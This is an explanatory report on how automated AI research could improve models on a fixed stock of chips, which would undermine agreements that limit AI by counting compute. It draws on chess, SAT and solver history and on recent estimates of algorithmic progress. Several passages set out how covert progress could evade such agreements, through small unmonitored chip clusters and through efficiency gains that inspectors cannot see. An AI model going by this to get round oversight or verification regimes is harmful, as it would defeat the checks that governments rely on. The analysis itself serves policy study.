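# Automated AI research under a fixed compute budget: what it does to limits on AI development

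## What AI progress is made of, and why agreements count chips

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Companies already automate part of this work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that if an international agreement on AI ever enters into force, AI systems will by then do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it. This research runs on computer chips, but it can improve AI without new ones, because a better training method or a cleaner dataset produces a better model on the chips a company already owns. This is a problem for governments because most proposals for limiting AI by agreement rely on counting chips or the calculations they perform.

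### Compute, algorithms and data

A modern AI model consists of many simple calculations and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training process sets the weights automatically by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring the errors in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them.

AI progress has three inputs. *Compute* is the computing work that chips do. *Algorithms* are the structure of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the code that implements both. *Data* is the material the model trains on, which for a language model is mostly text. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe compute as an engine and data as its fuel. They add skilled people as a further input, since people have to devise the algorithms and run the process.

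GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is an example of progress from more compute. It was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a conversation, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Progress can also come from a new idea, such as the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

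Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, code or data, such as the transformer, that give the same result with less compute or a better result with the same compute. Data counts because better ways of filtering or generating text are techniques too. Forethought, a research organisation, uses "software" for everything apart from the hardware, including network designs, training rules, ways of getting good data, prompts (the instructions a finished model receives) and scaffolding. Scaffolding consists of the ordinary programs around a model that let it use a web browser or split a task among several copies of itself.

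### Where the compute goes

Developers build a model in stages, some of which take far more compute than others. During pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from an enormous, varied body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Post-training takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour, although machine-generated training data is reducing the labour.

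Running finished models, whether for customers or inside the company, also takes compute, called inference compute. Researchers use experiment compute to test most ideas on smaller models before they risk a large run.

The balance among these uses has been shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, are the best-known product of that shift. The shift weakens any policy that covers only the largest training runs.

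A research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out steps of AI research, draws on two of these budgets. It uses inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas. On a fixed stock of chips the two compete, because chip time used for the agent's reasoning is not available for its experiments.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and effective compute

Negotiators need units of measurement to limit any of this. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set size, move all but small groups of AI chips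 into monitored facilities, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but the draft defines its terms precisely enough to use in calculations.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that some 30 models had passed that mark by 2025.

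Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, usually against Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That much computing speed is one H100-equivalent, whatever chips supply it. A single H100 at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for one training run. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years, and ten thousand would take a little over a day. Real runs take longer because they never get full speed out of their chips. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because an illegally large run on so few chips would be too slow to be practical.

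Neither unit measures algorithmic progress, so analysts use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. Suppose developers in the base year need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model to a certain test score, and a later method needs only a third of that. Training with 10^24 FLOP using the new method then counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, but an inspector who counts operations finds only 10^24 and nothing unusual. The factor of three matches the yearly gain that Scher and colleagues take from historical trends.

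Effective compute is a rough measure, however. It depends on estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result, which is clear when the gain is pure efficiency but unclear when a model does something its predecessors could not do at all. Forethought separates efficiency gains from capability gains for this reason, but acknowledges that the two overlap. A developer who reduces the compute needed for training can use what is freed up to train a larger model, and larger models tend to have new abilities.

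### Why agreements count chips

An agreement between rivals is worth little unless each can check that the other is complying. Verification covers methods that give one party good reason to be more confident that another is keeping to the rules. Scher includes inspections, whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering and some measures that make violations harder.

Agreements count chips because chips are relatively easy to monitor and control. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of them in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can stop their sale or shipment. Each chip's speed is known, which makes a limit easy to write down and a declared stock easy to audit. Few firms are involved in making them, which MIRI stresses in explaining why its draft starts from hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese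 manufacturer TSMC fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few governments with influence over those firms could track most new chips from the factory onwards.

Algorithms, data and trained models have none of these properties. They are files or ideas. Anyone who learns a better training method can use it without depriving others of it, and it can cross a border in an email or in someone's memory. Sastry and colleagues rest much of their case for governing compute on this contrast. They also acknowledge that algorithmic progress could undermine compute governance, as could narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute.

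Scher judges that a secret AI project would be harder to find than past covert weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical presence and research needs relatively few of them. He cites an estimate by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would leave alone groups of chips up to twice that size.

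That estimate doesn't settle the matter, since the other half of the innovations took more compute. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a team that wants to push the frontier has to run bigger tests, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Scher notes that it is not publicly established how tightly compute limits frontier research. How well chip limits would hold up depends a good deal on the answer.

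### Better models on the same chips

Suppose a country honours an agreement of this kind. It owns 10,000 H100-equivalents, has declared them all, buys no more, and never starts a training run above the limit. It also uses those chips to run research agents that review earlier results, propose changes to the training method, test them on small models and keep what works. After a year, the country's training methods are three times as efficient.

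When the inspectors return, they count 10,000 H100-equivalents and find no run above the limit in the logs. But those chips can now do what 30,000 would have done a year earlier, and the largest permitted training run produces a model that used to take three times the FLOP limit. That model is a better research agent than the last one, and the next year's research starts with it. Some gains may not count as training. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so better prompts and scaffolding, which leave the parameters unchanged, add nothing to the training FLOP count.

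Human researchers have always improved methods on existing chips too. But Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for a government to track. Research agents are software, so whoever has one can run as many copies as the chips allow, and the supply of research labour no longer depends on the number of experts.

Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this. They would restrict research as well as training, arguing that limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They also warn that once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their framework concentrates on training, and they say controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

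The idea of automated AI research is decades older than today's AI chips. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

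Good's argument did not separate better software from better hardware, but Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a short account of a talk he had given with Carl Shulman, did. They argued that if a lack of computing power is holding AI back, the first human-level system will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. That will leave little for extra copies, and progress from then on can go no faster than new hardware arrives. If a lack of ideas is holding AI back, hardware will have piled up by the time of the breakthrough, which will lead at once to many copies and a sudden jump.

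Forethought examines the case that looked slow in 2010, in which hardware stays constant from the day AI systems can do all AI research. It asks whether software gains alone could be enough for better AI to do better research that produces still better AI. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress would then keep accelerating, which it calls a software intelligence explosion, and that regulators would soon learn little about the leading developers' AI from measures of computing power.

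There are doubts about both halves of this. Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that recent models have gained most on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, and sees no reason to infer from this that they have the other skills research takes. Forethought notes that the software gains on record all date from years when the supply of chips was growing fast and researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, so some of the progress that seems to come from clever ideas may have come from the extra hardware.

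## How much software has improved on unchanged hardware

The draft treaty's figure of a threefold yearly gain comes from the history of AI training, which is short and roughly measured. Older kinds of software have a longer record and can be tested more cleanly, because many of the old programs still exist and some still run.

To separate software gains from hardware gains, researchers run an old program and a new one that do the same job on both an old computer and a new one. Comparing the two programs on one machine shows how much the software improved, and comparing one program on the two machines shows how much the hardware improved. These two gains may not account for the whole improvement, because the new program may rely on memory or processor features that the old machine lacks.

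When hardware and software change together, it is easy to credit the wrong one for an improvement. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for MIRI, describes a Swedish rating list for chess programs on which the top rating jumped at the end of 2008. The organisers had just moved to a faster computer, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. The top rating also jumped on two other lists that had kept their old computers, so Grace concluded that both the faster computer and the stronger program mattered.

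### Chess

The Elo scale turns the results of chess games into ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the points. Grace estimated that the best chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that faster hardware accounted for about half of that gain, though she called the hardware estimates very noisy.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how well a newer chess program would play on older computers. The program was Stockfish 8, a strong engine that doesn't use a neural network. Hippke limited how many positions it could examine, to imitate slower computers, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines. For comparison, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. Hippke first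 estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop PC sold in 1994.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke replaced general figures for processor speed with measurements of Stockfish on simulated old PCs. That moved the date to 1997 for when a PC running Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level. PC programs of the period didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of better hardware. Some of the simulated PCs had more memory than the real ones, and Hippke estimates that the computing speeds assigned to the earliest years could be off by a factor of a few.

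Extra compute helped Stockfish much less when it already had a lot. Halving the number of positions it could examine lowered its rating by 14 Elo points at the top of the range Hippke tested and by 335 points near the bottom. A change that raises the rating a lot on a slow machine can therefore raise it only a little on a fast one.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for a test of old chess engines on new hardware. Hippke tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish on a modern computer, so the gap was too large for the match to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play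 as well as the newer one.

Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster in those eight years. Hippke gave Stockfish 3 eight times the compute, which closed half of the rating gap on an independent list and 30 per cent of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke concluded that software accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the progress. The games were at most 30 seconds each, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

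Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, which its developers trained on modern computers. The 32-fold figure counts compute used during play but not during this training. Engines that depend more on neural networks gain less on old machines. Hippke found that one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s PC, and that some older machines may be unable to run such a network at all.

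### SAT solvers

Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Many such problems arise in industry, and researchers have held competitions between SAT solvers since the early 1990s.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the full swap. They took three solvers from between 1996 and 2003 and three from between 2016 and 2019, and ran them all on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. Averaging over the three solvers in each group gives the number of problems solved:

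| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers (1996–2003) | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers (2016–2019) | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did somewhat better than old solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues also counted the problems that at least one solver in a group could solve, and the total was 124 for both combinations. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, but that neither had clearly contributed more.

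The table also shows how much the gains from hardware and software depend on each other. New solvers on the new computer solve 138 more problems than old solvers on the old one. New hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, so about half of the total gain comes from combining them. The number of problems solved within a time limit is a crude measure, so the exact share means little, but a country that froze its hardware in 1999 would have missed a lot of what SAT researchers later achieved.

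MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition and solved 195 problems on the 2019 server, more than any other solver. On the Pentium III it solved only 77, fewer than either of the other modern solvers and fewer than the best old solver did on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected it was partly because MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

The choice of which solvers to compare favoured the old ones. Fichte and colleagues left out three programs from around 2000 because even the best of them solved fewer than 20 problems on a modern machine. Most solvers of that time tried values and backtracked at dead ends. Around the turn of the century, solvers began to record why each dead end had failed so that they could avoid similar ones. This improved performance so much that researchers in the field call it a revolution. A comparison that started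 before this change would show a much larger improvement from software.

The size of the gain also depends on how hard the problems are. Grace looked at competitions held between 2007 and 2011, in which all solvers ran on the same hardware, and found overall improvements of 5 to 15 per cent a year. In one set of randomly generated problems, the types that had taken longest became on average 76 per cent quicker to solve, while nearly all those that had taken less than a second became slower.

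### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best value of a total, such as the lowest cost of running a factory, when every constraint is a weighted sum. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. This makes the problems much harder, because a solver may have to search an enormous number of combinations.

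*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from 2001 and 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, using whichever solver was fastest for each problem. The newer software was about 9 times faster on linear problems and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. To measure the hardware improvement, the study ran one old solver on both machines, and it was about 20 times faster on the modern desktop than on a Pentium III. Software and hardware together made solving about 180 times faster for linear problems and 1,000 times faster for mixed-integer ones.

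A 50-fold gain over 19 years works out at about 23 per cent a year. That average understates the progress because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. Koch and colleagues list 149 problems that no old solver could finish within 24 hours, and at least one new solver finished each of them within six hours.

Even among the problems that both generations could solve, the speed-ups varied widely. One problem took more than 32 hours with the old solver on the old computer and under three seconds with the new solver on the new computer, a speed-up of more than 43,000 times. Another was solved only 33 times faster. The biggest gains came when a new solver could avoid most of the search tree. On the 32-hour problem, the old solver examined over 28,000 branches, while the new one needed a single step.

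Some of the software improvement in this comparison came from adapting solvers to new hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, which the old ones mostly couldn't, and programmers had to redesign the algorithms substantially to do this. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI now runs on, because GPUs suit dense blocks of numbers and these problems consist mostly of zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes part of solvers' continuing progress to more effective use of GPUs for linear programs.

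### How typical these examples are

These three fields are famous partly because they improved so much. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had in many areas vastly exceeded gains from faster processors, citing progress in linear solvers as evidence. Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a prominent benchmark of this kind and had an incentive to find large gains.

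*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace improvements in 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for solving one problem exactly. It compared algorithms by how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, rather than by timing programs.

The same algorithmic improvement can help far more on larger inputs. If an early sorting method needs about n² steps to sort n items and a later one needs about n times the logarithm of n, the later method takes about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

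About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and some of those algorithms may already be as good as mathematics allows. Another 14 per cent had improved enormously, typically because the steps needed grew exponentially with problem size in an early method but not in a later one. For problems with a thousand items, only 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 30 per cent for a million items and 43 per cent for a billion. The median family improved by 6 per cent a year at a thousand items and 28 per cent a year at a billion, and it improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items.

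Hardware improved smoothly over these decades, while algorithms improved in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson can't tell whether the pace fell because researchers ran out of easy discoveries, reached the theoretical limits or moved on to approximate methods.

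Step counts don't measure how long each step takes, and a method with a better growth rate can still be useless if its fixed overhead is huge. Sherry and Thompson checked for rising overhead in the 65 per cent of families for which they could reconstruct the full step count, and found almost no systematic increase. But they excluded approximate methods, such as neural network training.

### Machine learning before and after 2012

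When Grace surveyed machine learning in 2013, it seemed to be one of the fields where software improved slowly. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, after which further gains were extremely difficult. Another researcher, Roger Moore, believed that the error rate for transcribing conversational speech was approaching a lower limit of 20 to 50 per cent.

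The plateau had already begun to end in October 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the other teams. Yann LeCun, who had helped to invent the type of neural network they used, told one of Grace's correspondents that it was his old design plus a few tricks, and that an extremely efficient implementation on GPUs had made the difference. This plateau ended when an existing idea got enough compute. A country that isn't adding chips may also have good ideas that it lacks the compute to exploit.

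Hernandez and Brown used the winning network, AlexNet, as the baseline for the first well-known measurement of algorithmic progress in AI. They found that matching its accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated a faster rate for image recognition, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses that estimate with an 80 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.

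For language models, the standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Using models from 2012 to 2023, the paper found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year, halving about every eight months. At their own rate of improvement, linear-programming solvers would need more than nine years to match one year of this progress. Chip speeds also improved quickly over the same period, but the records of SAT and linear programming gave no reason to expect software gains this large.

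Other approaches gave similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, compares two of them with the eight-month halving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was a factor of about 4 a year. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated a factor of about 3 a year from prices, after removing the fall in hardware prices and using only openly available models to reduce the effect of competition. Amodei's figure is a guess, and although he has inside information, he also has a company to promote, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

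### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newer estimates are higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (December 2025) found that almost all the evidence points to very fast progress, with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But the estimates rest on few observations and doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result nearly tenfold. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

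The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) proposed a much higher figure, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. For a given level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, the analysis identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute needed to reach that level. Repeating this at many levels gives a set of slopes.

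The median slope is a 16-fold fall in the compute requirement each year. Averaging the different levels with the author's own weights gives a fall of about 60-fold, which means the requirement halves every two months. The author doesn't fully trust either number. After considering other research, the author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

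If software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a training run needs 1/9 of the compute after two years. At 16 times a year it needs 1/256, and at 60 times it needs 1/3,600.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, and their data end in 2023. MIRI's estimate uses later models and includes post-training. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who argued with the MIRI author about the method, nevertheless agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to repeat something another developer has already done.

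Catching up is easier than leading. A developer that follows knows the target is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. It can also train a smaller model on text written by a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the stronger model's ability using relatively little compute. The leader has no stronger model to copy. Frontier progress, the yearly gain in what a leader can get from its own compute, could therefore be much slower than 16 times a year even if MIRI's figures are correct. The catch-up rate is relevant to whether a small covert project could reproduce last year's best model, but it is a poor measure of how fast research agents could improve on the best existing model with a fixed stock of chips.

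The choice of test also affects the result. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate was too high because developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests, and because test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make a later model look more capable than it is, and so make its training look more efficient. The commenter also argued that, with reasoning models, some of the saving in training compute may only have moved to inference compute. The author counted reasoning training as a real advance in method.

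Another worry was that some of MIRI's lines start from wasteful early models, such as xAI's Grok, which make every later model look efficient. The author replied that the levels without the doubtful models still show 16- to 26-fold falls per year, so those models can't be the main cause of the high result. This answers the objection about Grok but doesn't address leaked test questions, which would affect every level.

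### The compute behind the discoveries

All of these AI figures compare the compute used in training runs and leave out what developers used to find the better method, including failed experiments and trial runs at intermediate size. If a new method lets a company train its next model with a tenth of the compute, finding that method may have taken many times the compute saved. Outsiders who adopt the method later avoid almost all of that search, which is one more reason why catching up looks as if it takes so little compute. A country with a fixed stock of chips has to use the same chips for both the search and the training.

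The older fields have a similar gap. Koch and Fichte held the hardware fixed when the programs ran, but the people who wrote the newer programs had two decades of steadily faster computers to try their ideas on. This can matter a lot. Hippke explains that the developers of the chess engine Stockfish test a change to the code by playing thousands of very short games, because long ones would take too much computing time. The 2021 engine would still beat the 2013 engine on a 2013 computer, but nobody knows whether its developers could have found all the same improvements with only 2013 computers to test them on.

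The economist Robin Hanson offered a general version of this idea in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* to explain why software and hardware so often contribute about equally, as Grace had found in several fields. He suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but limited hardware makes most of them hard to explore, so each improvement in hardware lets researchers try more of them. This theory can be tested because processors have stopped getting much faster at sequential work but continue to get better at parallel work. If Hanson is right, parallel algorithms should keep improving at the old pace, while purely sequential ones should slow down.

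If the same holds for AI, Forethought is right to suspect that extra hardware produced some of the recorded software gains. Grace's records can't settle this, because they track how much programs improved but contain little about the labour and compute used to improve them. That also limits their use for estimating the returns to research effort. A University of Chicago group tried to answer the question for AI by examining past advances, and reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

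## How research agents turn a fixed chip budget into better models

How much a country can discover without adding chips depends on how much compute each discovery takes and how much of the other work involved research agents can do. Until recently, people did most of that other work.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher wants to improve the web text a language model trains on, and suspects that a small program could learn to recognise the useful pages. Training only on those pages might give a better model for the same compute.

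Coming up with ideas takes labour and almost no compute. Researchers read earlier results and decide which of many possible changes to try first. An agent doing this uses only inference compute, but people still do most of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks down the company's coding-agent output by type of work and shows that high-level planning is a minimal share.

The next step is to write the code, which includes the filter, the program that runs it over the whole collection of pages, and the scripts that train test models. This step is also nearly all labour, and agents do much more of it. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in OpenAI's breakdown, and it has grown since.

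The team first trains two small models that differ only in whether their text went through the filter, then gives both the same tests. This step uses experiment compute, and agents can do the labour of launching runs, fixing crashes and reading results. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, the Google researcher Jeff Dean recommended testing 100,000 ideas on a problem a thousandth of full size and scaling up the promising ones. His colleague Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, said that an idea that seems certain to work has a 2 per cent chance of working if the researcher is brilliant. At those odds, a team needs about 50 attempts per success. When agents write the code for each attempt, chips make up a larger share of the cost and labour a smaller one.

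Ideas that pass go on to medium-sized models and then large ones. These stages mostly use compute, and agents help least here because a large run takes just as long when an agent launches it. Shazeer said experiments at the largest scale are the one thing that doesn't speed up. A company does one such run at a time, and its best people study it to work out why it is or isn't going well.

In a project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a group of agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was based on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents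 closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

In the last step the team adds the filter to the recipe for its next model. Someone has to check that it works alongside everything else in the recipe, because gains overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of well-known improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold cut in the compute needed, but the measured cut was 7.9-fold. This step uses the compute of the final training run, which the developer would have done anyway. Some improvements don't need a training run at all. If the team finds a way to run a finished model with less compute, engineers only have to change the software that serves it.

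### One stock of chips, four uses

A developer's chips serve customers, run research agents, run experiments and train final models. Final training takes a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data (training data generated by other models). Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so research accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

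Research agents are a newer use. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Denain and Wu assume that a chip about as fast as an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, so $600 would rent 8 to 17 chips for a day. OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit margin, so the actual number of chips is probably lower, but still several per researcher.

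An example with invented round numbers shows how the four uses affect each other. A developer has 10,000 H100-equivalents, each averaging a third of its top speed, so together they perform about 10^26 FLOP a year. It assigns 4,000 chips to customers, 2,000 to agents, 3,000 to experiments and 1,000 to final training. In a year, the experiment chips can do 10,000 small tests of 10^21 FLOP, 100 medium tests of 10^23 FLOP and ten confirming runs of 10^24 FLOP, with a third of their compute going to each size. The training chips can do ten final runs of 10^24 FLOP.

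The agents then find a way to run models with half the compute. Serving the same customers now takes 2,000 chips and running the same agents takes 1,000, so the developer moves the 3,000 spare chips to experiments. Later the agents find a training method that reaches the same result with half the compute, and it works on small models too. Most experiments consist of training a model, so the experiment chips can now run twice as many experiments. The last column of the table shows how many chips the same work would have taken at the start.

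| Use | Chips at the start | Chips after cheaper inference | Work after both gains, in starting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Running agents | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Experiments | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Final training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The developer can run four times as many experiments without buying more chips. More efficient serving has sped up research into training, and the resulting gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed for the next round of experiments.

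Real gains would probably be smaller. Customers tend to use more of a service when it gets cheaper, which would absorb some of the freed chips. Some experiments test how to run models and would not benefit from better training. Four times as many experiments may not produce four times as many discoveries. The developer also has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. If agents propose ideas faster than 3,000 chips can test them, it would do better to run fewer agents and more experiments.

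On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the chips it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one research use of compute, the compute will naturally shift to others. This evidence covers one week at one company, but the same would probably happen under an agreement that limited only large training runs, since those use a minority of research compute.

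### What 36 innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to discover the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models at their release, and their developers had described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 pre-training techniques used in these models and their direct predecessors and found the paper behind each one. For each paper, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in it, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

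Some of the most important techniques took very little compute. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. One H100 at full speed could repeat all of them in about 11 hours.

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of them are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a short test is enough to show they work. The test may still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, took almost no FLOP but required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. At the high end, researchers used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP to develop multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text ahead instead of one.

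Barnett then simulated two caps by checking which techniques would have exceeded them. One limited total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which Scher rounds to 10^21 FLOP. The other limited hardware to 8 H100s. Each would have blocked only about half of the techniques, and Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A group of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours at full speed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, so such clusters could easily go unnoticed.

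A single training run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP uses as much compute as 1,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP. None of Barnett's 36 techniques used that much, even counting all the models in a paper together. All 36 combined used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or one and a half times the ceiling for a single run.

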